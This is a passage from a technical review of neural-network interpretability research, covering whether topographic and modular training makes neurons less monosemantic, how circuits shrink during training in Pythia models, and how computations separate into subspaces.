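### Were the units really clusters?

Ranka and colleagues call each set of 16 units a "topographic cluster", but they chose the units by how active they were and checked their positions afterwards. In the strongly penalised networks, the chosen units were 9.95 grid steps apart on average, about 6% closer than in the unpenalised ones. Sixteen random units would average 10.62 steps, and a solid 4-by-4 block would average 2.1. Eight pairs of neighbours scattered at random would average about 10.0, so pairs alone could explain the result.

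The intermediate setting, $\alpha=0.1$, fits the idea of clusters even less well. The units there were no closer together than expected by chance, yet more than half of the total rise in the patching ratio had already happened. The rise in causal influence therefore can't depend mainly on units gathering in one place.

Redundancy is one of at least two more mundane explanations. A penalty on differences between neighbouring units pushes them towards becoming near-copies of each other. The 16 most active units would then include several copies that all push the prediction the same way, while the effects of 16 random units partly cancel. The activity did become more redundant as the penalty grew. The number of directions needed to capture 95% of its variation fell from 167 to 158 to 142, in line with what Deb and colleagues found. But copies would mostly be neighbours, so redundancy explains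 the result for the strongest penalty better than the result for the weaker one.

The comparison also favours the chosen units from the start. Images of the class activate them strongly, so copying in activations from one of those images probably changes them more than it changes random units. This may be why the ratio is 1.68 even without a penalty. If the penalty makes activity more uneven, with a few units responding very strongly, the ratio will rise whether or not the computation is better organised. A better control would have been random units whose activations change by a similar amount.

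Even taken at face value, the ratio shows only that the favoured units have more influence than others. A natural next step in testing whether they form a module would be to disable them and check that performance on other classes holds up.

### How many experiments is sixty?

The main result has $p<0.0001$, based on 60 data points at each penalty strength, one for each of 20 classes in three networks. The classes in one network share all their weights, so they aren't 20 independent tests of what the penalty does to training. When Ranka and colleagues treated each network as one data point, they got $p=0.082$, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They call this test underpowered, which is almost unavoidable with three seeds.

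The effect is probably still real in these networks. The three strongly penalised networks had average ratios of 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all well above the unpenalised average of 1.68. It is uncertain how large the effect would be over many training runs, and whether it would appear on other data.

### Which neurons, and which features?

The flat neuron score also calls for caution because of where the neurons are. The 384 units are the outputs of the attention layer, and the network adds them to a running total without passing each one through an activation function. They therefore lack the usual kind of privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect one meaning per unit. The penalty does treat the units' coordinates as special, but it rewards neighbouring units for being alike, not individual units for being selective. A flat score would be more surprising in Deb and colleagues' language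 models, where the penalty is applied to a layer whose outputs do go through an activation function. The coarseness of the 100 classes, discussed above, is another reason for caution.

Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth block to see whether superposition had decreased. The average number of active features fell by 11%, from 1,274 without the penalty to 1,134 under the strongest one, and the share of features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. But the reported averages contradict their description of an autoencoder that keeps only 32 features active at a time. An appendix describes a different version, with 1,536 features and a penalty on their activations, in which about 1,300 were active at once.

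An autoencoder with 85% of its features active is not very sparse. Its average feature scored 0.021, the same as a feature that responds equally to 91 of the 100 classes, so the features were far less selective than the neurons whose meanings they were supposed to separate. Accuracy also accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features across the nine networks. These results are therefore weak evidence about superposition in either direction.

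### Other ways to reward locality or modularity

A second topographic study, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026), has a well-matched control. It fine-tuned two copies of a trained model that handles images, sound and text. Both copies were trained on the same data, but only one was trained with a term that rewards nearby units for having correlated activity. Both had selective units "of comparable size and strength" for faces, speech and other categories. These units formed large patches in the topographic copy but were scattered in the other.

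So position can change while selectivity stays the same. But selectivity had little chance to change in either copy, because the fine-tuning used only about 4,500 videos and trained the model to reproduce its original outputs.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also intervened on the topographic model. Suppressing the 10% of vision units most selective for faces reduced face identification to almost nothing but largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories left face identification nearly intact. This is good evidence that face processing is separable, but not that the layout caused the separation. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations are possible in models without a layout.

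Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, built locality into a language model's architecture by letting units in its attention layers interact only with nearby units on a grid. Preferences for one kind of sentence over another, such as sentences with animate rather than inanimate subjects, formed smooth regions on the grid, but average activity was highly similar for the two kinds. An orderly map can therefore consist of units that respond to nearly everything, with slight preferences that vary smoothly across the grid.

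Other methods target the connections between units. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives neurons positions in space, charges the network for long connections, and swaps neurons during training to shorten them, until modules become visible to the naked eye. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assign neurons to clusters before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure is

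$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$. When they divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters as cleanly as their algorithm could, $C$ was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

This design avoids the main weakness of the patching study because the clusters are fixed in advance. Golechha and colleagues ran their classifier with one cluster switched off, and then with only that cluster switched on. One of the four clusters was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for recognising trucks, which comes close to a double dissociation. In GPT-2 fine-tuned the same way, one or two clusters were enough for most predictions, while without the penalty a large share needed three or four.

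These tests measure what groups of neurons do. The cluster that mainly recognised ships also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds, and its neurons might each respond to all three, like those in the paired network described earlier. The result is compatible with the weak form of the paradox, but confirming that form would require measuring how monosemantic the neurons in the same networks are.

Specialised groups of neurons may also depend on each other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method that makes groups compete for inputs, so each group's activity comes to correlate with particular classes. The groups specialised even when all of them stayed active during training, but they could work individually only when training sent each input to a few of them.

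The closest thing to independent support for the paradox comes from models of the brain. *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* describes networks whose neurons sit in three-dimensional space and have communication constrained by sparse connections. These networks developed both modular wiring and neurons with mixed selectivity. This shows that the two can coexist, but not that neurons become more mixed as wiring becomes more modular.

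*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) provides a counterexample. It uses a penalty inspired by noise that grows with a neuron's activation. On tasks made of separate parts, this penalty produced modular networks and neurons selective for particular inputs, which kept overall activation low. Ordinary training on the same kind of task did not find modular solutions. Training for organisation therefore does not always leave the neuron score flat. The result may depend on whether the penalty encourages individual neurons to specialise, which a reward for resembling neighbouring neurons does not.

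## Do neurons become less monosemantic as networks train and grow?

In the strong form of the paradox, neurons become more mixed as circuits become more organised. We can look for this over the course of training and across model sizes, but the two comparisons could give different results. Training changes the roles of a fixed set of neurons, whereas a larger model has extra neurons and could devote some of them to one feature each without making the others more mixed.

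### A grammar circuit that shrinks during training

English verbs agree with their subjects even when another noun comes between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked the ability of Pythia language models to follow this rule, using copies saved at intervals during training. They studied Pythia-1b, which has about a billion weights, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m.

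Their measurements start from how strongly a model prefers one verb to another. Take a base sentence $b$, "The key to the cabinet", and a source sentence $s$, "The keys to the cabinet". The agreement gap $G$ is the average of

$$\log\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}$$

over many such pairs. It should be positive on the base sentences, where it is called $G^b$, and negative on the source sentences, where it is called $G^s$. To test a set of components $C$, Yao and colleagues ran the base sentence and overwrote the activations of $C$, either with their averages or with their values from the source sentence. This gives two scores:

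$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G^b-G^{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G^b},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G^b-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b-G^s}.$$

Necessity is 100% if averaging out $C$ removes the preference for the right verb. Sufficiency is 100% if changing $C$ alone reverses the preference as fully as changing the subject of the sentence does.

At step 512 of training, the models still favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b got both sentences right in 99% of pairs, and the typical Pythia-410m run reached 97%. Accuracy later fell to 95% and 92%. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject word and counted how many of the top ones it took to reach 50% on both scores. The table gives the median for the eight of ten runs of the smaller model that trained normally.

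| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410m, median | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

The circuits shrank mostly early in training, and not steadily. In the two remaining runs, training had sudden setbacks and the circuits grew again. One circuit went from 35 neurons to 255, and only one of the original 35 remained.

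The route through the network also changed. At step 2,000, two attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1b carried most of the information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had overtaken them. The lower of its two scores was 67% by the end of training, while that of the head that led at step 2,000 had fallen from 49% to 4%. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs. The neurons were more stable than the heads. In Pythia-1b, 18 of the 21 neurons that sufficed at step 18,000 were still in the final set, and most of the important neurons switched from feeding the old head to feeding the new one.

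The counts in the table probably exaggerate the shrinking somewhat, because they cover only the subject word. Late in training, neurons at the preposition and at the point of prediction also became important, so some of the work may have moved to neurons the table doesn't count. But a broader check found a change in the same direction. Yao and colleagues measured how much necessity a pool of 1,024 neurons added beyond that of the attention heads. The 16 highest-ranked neurons accounted for 12% of this gain at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training.

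### Small circuits and clean neurons

In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues hand-built a circuit from 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject word and eight where the model predicts the verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages cuts the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Copying in its activations from the other sentence moves the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%, where 100% would be a full reversal to −3.48. The circuit also works on sentences with relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, but its sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb. Yao and colleagues do not consider the circuit complete, since another head and the neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal.

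Even in a circuit this small, five of the eight neurons at the prediction end push towards the wrong verb, and removing all five widens the agreement gap by 25%.

The circuit's small size also doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, because each of the 18 could have any number of other functions. Yao and colleagues tested the ten neurons at the subject word on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words that aren't nouns, each placed after "The". The neurons responded strongly to plurals and hardly at all to anything else, so they look like plural detectors. But, as with k-sparse probing, a neuron that also fires for something outside the test, such as computer code, would pass. The test also covers only the finished model, so it can't show whether these neurons became more or less monosemantic as the circuit shrank.

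Shrinking circuits are, if anything, a reason to expect neurons to become less mixed. Suppose a model performs $K$ functions, each with a circuit of $m$ neurons out of a total of $N$. The average neuron then takes part in $Km/N$ functions. If every circuit shrank as much as the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, which went from 555 neurons to 31, and $K$ stayed the same, the average neuron would take part in about one-eighteenth as many functions. For neurons to become more mixed, $K$ would have to grow faster than the circuits shrink, which is possible because the model keeps learning long after it has learned agreement.

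### Neurons that specialise during training

*TopK Language Models* reports neurons that became more specialised during training, in models with an unusual design. All but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations and set the rest to zero. The "neurons" are the coordinates of the running total that each layer passes to the next. Selecting the largest coordinates makes them a privileged basis.

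The paper tracks two entropies through the training of a 24-layer model. One measures how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over the vocabulary, and the other measures how varied in meaning the words that activate it most are. The lower end of the range fell for both, so the most specialised neurons became more specialised. In the first thousand steps, one of them responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later the same coordinate did so in nearly every layer. Artificially raising its activation made the finished model write about power plants and engines.

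Training therefore doesn't always make neurons more mixed, but the result may not carry over to ordinary models, because this design rewards specialisation. The limit of 64 activations also came in gradually over the first fifth of training, which could account for part of the fall in entropy. On a set of easy science questions, the smaller of the two 24-layer models scored 31%, compared with 56% for a similar model without the limit, although the paper describes accuracy as largely unaffected.

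Neurons that recur across training runs provide indirect evidence about ordinary models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five copies of a small language model trained from different random starting points. They called a neuron universal if its activity closely matched that of a neuron in another copy, beyond the match expected after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at step 100,000 to 5.7% at step 300,000, and over 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The study didn't measure selectivity, but if recurring neurons tend to be more selective, as some evidence below suggests, their growing share is weak evidence against the strong form.

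*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* counts the neurons that recur between two training runs of Pythia-410m, the model in which Yao and colleagues tracked the agreement circuit. The count fell from 9,770 at step 1,000 to 3,787 at step 10,000, roughly when the agreement circuits were shrinking fastest. It then rose to about 5,200 by step 25,000 and stayed there.

That fall is weak evidence for the strong form, because the pattern was inconsistent across model sizes. The count fell by 44% in a 160-million-weight model but more than doubled in a 70-million-weight one. Recurrence is also a poor stand-in for selectivity so early in training. After a thousand steps the models may have learned little beyond which words are common, and two runs could easily share thousands of crude neurons that reflect word frequency.

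None of these studies measures both circuits and neurons, as a test of the strong form would require. Yao and colleagues tracked the agreement circuit but didn't score its neurons over time, and *TopK Language Models* scores neurons but doesn't measure circuits. Scoring the circuit's neurons for monosemanticity at each of Yao and colleagues' checkpoints would test the strong form directly.

### The dispute over larger models

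*Learning from Emergence* began the debate about model size by proposing that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Its most striking evidence came from neurons that respond to French in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Switching off the French neuron made each model worse at predicting French text, but it harmed the larger models less.

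This shows that larger models depend less on any one French neuron, which is different from the neuron being more mixed. In all three models the damage was largely confined to French, as one would expect of a monosemantic neuron. A large model might have several monosemantic French neurons, so that losing one has little effect.

The paper went on to suppress monosemantic neurons deliberately. It identified them by how far an activation $z$ lies from the neuron's average $\bar z$, relative to its usual variance $S^2$:

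$$\phi=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

The score is based on the idea that a monosemantic neuron has low activation most of the time but responds strongly to its one feature. But a neuron that responds strongly to two rare, unrelated features would also score highly.

Simply replacing a high activation with the average does not suppress these neurons, because training either leaves the earlier layers unchanged or pushes the hidden activation even higher to compensate. The paper instead reverses the sign of the training signal at each neuron, so that the same pressure lowers the activation.

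The benefits were small. The average score of the language model BERT on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 with tuning. One of the simple replacement methods also raised it, to 79.8, even though that method made neurons more monosemantic in tests on an image classifier. The gains may therefore have come from disturbing the neurons during training, which can make a network more robust, rather than from reduced monosemanticity.

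*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* replied in 2024 that the link between model size and monosemanticity was unreliable. It measured monosemanticity indirectly, by multiplying a neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) by the overall size of its incoming weights. In a toy model, this score falls as more features share the same space. Pythia-410m scored higher than the 6.9-billion-weight model, as the earlier paper would predict. But the 1-billion-weight model scored lower than the 1.4-billion-weight one, and the two largest GPT-2 models scored higher than a smaller one, both contrary to the prediction.

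The 2024 paper then argued for encouraging monosemanticity, on the evidence that training GPT-2 models towards answers people prefer raised the score in early layers, although it fell in later ones. Llama layers have no bias terms, so for those models the paper used another stand-in, the dissimilarity between a layer's activations for different inputs. This dissimilarity also rose. But rotating a layer's activations leaves it unchanged, even if the rotation turns clean neurons into mixed ones. The measure therefore can't show whether features line up with neurons, and the Llama results have little bearing on monosemanticity.

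### More selective neurons, but a smaller share

Both papers looked for one answer for all of a model's neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* splits them into two groups. It runs the same text or images through two independently trained models and correlates the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the other. If two neurons are each other's best match, the paper calls them Rosetta Neurons. Untrained networks produced few such pairs, and so did trained networks when the inputs were scrambled so that the two models' inputs no longer matched.

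Across language models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights, the number of Rosetta Neurons followed a power law:

$$R=c\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Vision models gave the same range. An exponent below 1 means that the number grows but the share shrinks. If $\alpha=0.5$, a model with 100 times as many neurons has 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, which make up a tenth of their former share.

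Larger models often train on more data, which might have explained the pattern, so the paper compared Pythia models of five sizes after the same amount of training. The smallest had 517 Rosetta Neurons out of 3,072 neurons (17%), and the largest had 5,178 out of 98,304 (5%). The exponent was 0.68.

For selectivity in language models, the paper looked at which words a neuron promotes. It compared the neuron's output weights with the direction for each word in the vocabulary, and calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities $x$, whose mean is $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

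$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}-3 .$$

This measure is zero for a bell curve and large if a few words stand far from the rest. Its average rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero among the others. For vision models, the paper used an image-reading language model to classify neurons, as described earlier. The share classified as monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the rest.

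One Rosetta Neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights distinguishes JavaScript from other programming languages almost perfectly. The researchers ranked functions in six languages by how strongly they activated the neuron, then selected enough of the top-ranked functions to match the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The selection included nearly all of the JavaScript, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy and coverage) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations also looked like JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected by chance.

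The vision result is the best evidence here that many neurons become more mixed as models grow, since the non-Rosetta group is presumably most of the network. However, the test images came from an image generator that also changed with model size, so the larger models were tested on different images. This alone would not easily explain why scores rose for Rosetta neurons but fell for the others. In language models, the non-Rosetta neurons showed no such decline.

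Part of the rise in selectivity could come from stricter selection. A neuron with a single clear meaning is easier to match across models than a mixed one, and as the number of candidates grows, a neuron may need a clearer single meaning to be another's best match. The vision model DINOv3 is an exception to the pattern. It showed no clear power law, perhaps because its training includes an extra constraint on its internal activity.

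### A limited budget for clean neurons

The paper explains the two trends with a model in which features compete for monosemantic neurons. The model assumes superposition, and a later section covers its causes. Features are ranked by how much they help the network, and the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, so a few features matter a lot and most matter very little.

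Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which describes the neuron most devoted to it:

$$s_r=\frac{W_r^2}{\sigma_{\infty}^2+\sum_{k\neq r}W_k^2}.$$

Here $W_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ drives that neuron, and $\sigma_{\infty}^2$ is a fixed amount of noise. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three times as much of the neuron's variation as everything else combined.

The network then divides a limited amount of isolation among the features, choosing the scores that maximise

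$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N .$$

Because the logarithm gives diminishing returns, improving a badly mixed signal helps more than improving one that is already clean. The limit is proportional to the number of neurons because each neuron can carry only a limited amount of variation and $\kappa$ is a constant.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This means that $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is constant, which gives

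$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$ and zero for all the others. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows like $r_0^{\beta}$. The total has to match the budget $\kappa N$, so the cutoff grows like $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature needs some minimum isolation for its neuron to be recognisable in another model, the number of Rosetta Neurons grows like $N^{1/\beta}$ too. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

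With $\beta=2$, for example, multiplying the number of neurons by 100 multiplies the number of Rosetta Neurons by 10. Their average isolation also rises tenfold, while the average for the other neurons falls to a tenth. The important features are therefore represented by more isolated neurons, and a growing number of minor features share the others.

The model fits the pattern well, but nobody has measured $\beta$ separately in these networks, so the match in exponents is not an independent test of the model. The paper's simulations also reproduced the predicted trends, but the simulated neurons had the predicted isolation scores built in, so the simulations mainly check that the matching procedure can recover such a pattern if it exists.

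### How an average can mislead

In this model, the average isolation over all neurons doesn't change with size, because the scores add up to $\kappa N$ and dividing by the number of neurons, $N$, always gives $\kappa$. A researcher who looked only at this average would miss that one group had become much cleaner and the other much more mixed.

Whether neurons become less monosemantic on average can depend on the score, even for the same networks. Isolation has no upper limit, but most monosemanticity scores stop at 1. One such score is the fraction of a neuron's variation that comes from its main feature, $s_r/(1+s_r)$. This score can hardly rise once a neuron is nearly pure, so the gains among Rosetta Neurons no longer offset their shrinking share of all neurons. With $\beta=2$ and 100 times as many neurons, the average score falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, if thoroughly mixed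 neurons count as zero.

The average monosemanticity score can fall even when neither group of neurons has become more mixed. Rosetta Neurons make up 17% of neurons in the smallest of the five Pythia models and 5% in the largest. Suppose, using invented scores, that they score 0.5 in the smallest model and 0.7 in the largest, while all other neurons score 0.2 in both. The overall average then drops from 0.25 to 0.23, only because Rosetta Neurons make up a smaller share of the larger model.

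This partly settles the old dispute. Larger models can have a smaller proportion of monosemantic neurons, as *Learning from Emergence* supposed, and still have more of them in total, each more monosemantic than before. It also matters which of the two groups the network's circuits use. When the researchers switched off the 2,672 Rosetta Neurons in a Pythia model with 36,864 neurons, its predictions became much worse than when they switched off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. At least in that small model, the neurons that matter most individually belong to the group that becomes more monosemantic with size, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form. But the experiment measured the importance of the group as a whole, and the paper did not test whether circuits become more organised as models grow.

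## How can separate computations share the same neurons?

Nobody has yet shown that training produces the strong form of the paradox, but it is mathematically possible, as a layer of two neurons can illustrate.

### Two signals in two neurons

Suppose the layer carries two signals, $a$ and $b$, which vary independently around zero, each with a variance of 1. At first, $a$ lies along the direction $(1,0)$ and $b$ along $(0.5,\,0.866)$, so the neurons' activations are

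$$n_1=a+0.5\,b,\qquad n_2=0.866\,b.$$

The variances of independent signals add, so neuron 1 has a variance of $1+0.25$, of which $a$ supplies 80%. Neuron 2 carries only $b$. On average, the dominant signal supplies 90% of a neuron's variance, so both neurons are fairly monosemantic. But the directions of $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of 0.5, so a later layer that reads along the direction of $a$ gets $a+0.5\,b$, which includes interference from $b$.

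Now suppose that training moves $a$ to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ to $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

$$n_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each signal now supplies half of each neuron's variance, so the dominant share has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, the lowest value possible with two signals. But the overlap has fallen to zero, so reading along the direction of $a$ gives $a$ alone.

The table shows how much of each signal's variance remains after removing neurons or directions. Removing a neuron means setting it to zero, and removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it.

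| Removed | Before: $a$ left | Before: $b$ left | After: $a$ left | After: $b$ left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Neuron 2 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Direction of $a$ | 0% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Direction of $b$ | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

After the change, removing a direction deletes one signal and leaves the other intact, but removing either neuron damages both signals. The remaining neuron carries a mix of $a$ and $b$, and no later layer could recover either one exactly from it.

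This is a small example of the strong form, provided that "organised" means having directions at right angles. Someone who only ablated neurons would conclude that the layer had become less organised, since removing neuron 1 used to wipe out $a$ and largely spare $b$. In another sense, nothing changed. Even in the first arrangement, a later layer could recover $a$ exactly by computing $n_1-0.577\,n_2$, because the two contributions from $b$ cancel. The only drawback is that any noise in the neurons adds a third more variance to the result. Whether organisation rises or falls therefore depends on which kind is meant.

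### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity that match these three ways of looking at the example. They multiply a layer's activations $h$, a list of $D$ numbers, by a $D\times D$ matrix $Q$ and divide the result into blocks:

$$Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

Block $z_A$ is meant to serve function A, $z_B$ function B, and the residual $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. The levels differ in what $Q$ may do:

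- At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may rotate the activation space, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other.
- At the linear level, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the most it stretches any direction divided by the least. The subspaces may then meet at oblique angles.

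Each level includes the one before it. In the two-neuron example, the second arrangement separates perfectly at the orthogonal level, but the first does so only at the linear level.

The limit on stretching matters because, for any two directions that aren't parallel, some invertible matrix can separate them. Without a limit, two signals could count as separate even if the slightest noise would blur them together. For two directions with overlap $c$, the matrix needs a condition number of $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1-c)}$, which is 1.7 for an overlap of 0.5 and 14 for 0.99. If the layer is in superposition, with more signals than dimensions, no linear map can separate all of them exactly.

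To test a decomposition, Saha and colleagues apply $Q$, set one block to zero, convert the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network carry on. They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\bigl(0,\;\min(\text{intended drops})-\max(\text{collateral drops})\bigr).$$

A task's intended drop is the accuracy it loses when its own block is removed, and its collateral drop is the accuracy it loses when the other task's block is removed. The score uses the smaller of the two intended drops and the larger of the two collateral drops, so a single dissociation can't produce a high score.

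### Recurrent networks with mixed units

The most direct tests used recurrent networks, which update the same units repeatedly as input arrives. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 simple tasks from cognitive neuroscience. The Anti task requires the network to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and DM1 requires it to indicate which of two stimuli is stronger.

Some networks used the softplus activation function, $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth relative of the ReLU whose output is always positive. Others used tanh, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. For each unit, Saha and colleagues compared how much its activity varied during the two tasks:

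$$\frac{\text{Var}_A-\text{Var}_B}{\text{Var}_A+\text{Var}_B}.$$

A value near 1 or −1 means that the unit varies during only one of the tasks. In the softplus networks, 74% of units had values above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had taken such results as a sign that tanh networks have no modules.

To find the subspaces, Saha and colleagues adjusted $Q$ while training one linear readout to solve Anti from $z_A$ and another to solve DM1 from $z_B$. This favours blocks that contain enough information for their own task, but doesn't penalise them for containing information about the other. They then removed each block at every time step and tested the running network on 500 new trials per task.

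| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, the computations already separate by individual units. In the tanh networks, removing the units that varied most for one task harmed other tasks so much that the index was zero, and searching for a better set of units raised it only to 0.08. But rotation revealed a clear double dissociation in these networks.

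Two choices favour the flexible maps. The linear scores in the table match the highest values that Saha and colleagues found across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. They also checked each map every 100 rounds of training and kept the version that did best on an approximate measure of dissociation. Since they started each flexible map from the solution of a more restricted one, keeping the best version makes the scores likely to rise from left to right. This doesn't explain the size of the jump from 0.08 to 0.37, but it does make the further rise to 0.47 less informative.

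If the strong form were right, we would expect networks with more mixed units to separate their computations better. The tanh networks had more mixed units but a weaker dissociation at every level. This counts mildly against the strong form, though the comparison covers only one pair of tasks and the activation functions differ in other ways.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals, plus a cue indicating which to report. Neither sets of units nor rotations gave an index much above zero at any subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. A linear map with 15 dimensions per subspace reached 0.28. The motion and colour subspaces therefore seem to meet at oblique angles, like the directions in the first two-neuron arrangement.

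| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger collateral drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. The dissociation is stronger than that number suggests, because guessing would be right half the time, so even a network reduced to guessing on the intended task would have an index of at most 0.37.

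Removing the residual hurt both tasks about equally. So the two modules do not make up the whole computation, and some of what the tasks need is shared or duplicated outside them.

Saha and colleagues also found the single directions that best predicted the motion and colour signals. Each direction explained over three-quarters of its signal's variation, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore predict a signal well even if the network doesn't depend on it.

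Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) had reached a similar view of tanh networks without learning a map, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained networks on 15 tasks and measured how much each unit's activity varied during each stage of a task, such as seeing a stimulus or remembering it. When they compared the stages by their patterns of variation across units, the stages fell into similar groups in tanh networks and in networks with positive units, but in tanh networks the groups did not line up with particular units. This evidence is correlational, so it supports the finding that tanh networks are organised but doesn't replace the ablations.

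### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Large pretrained models don't come with two separate tasks, so Saha and colleagues used examples that share one property and differ in another. For images, the properties were content (the scene and its objects) and style (textures and colours), and they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. For sentences, the properties were meaning and syntax. They paired paraphrases, which share a meaning, and also paired sentences that share a grammatical template but use different words.

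They then trained $Q$ to bring matching examples together in the appropriate block. For an input $x$ with a counterpart $x^+$ that shares property A, and other inputs $x_j^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_A=-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_A(x),z_A(x^+))/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_A(x),z_A(x_j^-))/\tau\bigr)}.$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from distant ones. A second loss does the same for property B.

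The test was to look up an example's nearest neighbours in each subspace. For the image model Swin-Base, the style ratio is the share of neighbours with the right style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the same measure with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For the language model Pythia-410m, the scores measure how much better the right subspace is than the wrong one at finding the single best match. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means the wrong subspace never finds the match.

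| What $Q$ may do | Swin: style ratio | Swin: content ratio | Pythia: syntax | Pythia: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotate | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any limited linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

In Swin, individual neurons hardly separate content from style, but a linear map separates them well. In Pythia, rotation achieves nearly all of the separation, and reordering neurons alone achieves some. In the larger GPT-2 XL, reordering scores exactly zero, while a linear map scores 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning.

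Other tests suggest that the image subspaces capture more than quirks of the training pictures. On images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the content subspace matched shapes and the style subspace matched textures, although style matching was high in both. The style subspace better predicted activity in early areas of the human visual cortex, and the content subspace in later areas that recognise objects. ResNet image classifiers were an exception, with ResNet-50 reaching only 1.2 on both ratios even with a linear map.

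All these scores measure retrieval, so they don't show that the models use the subspaces separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest removing the content subspace to see whether a model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

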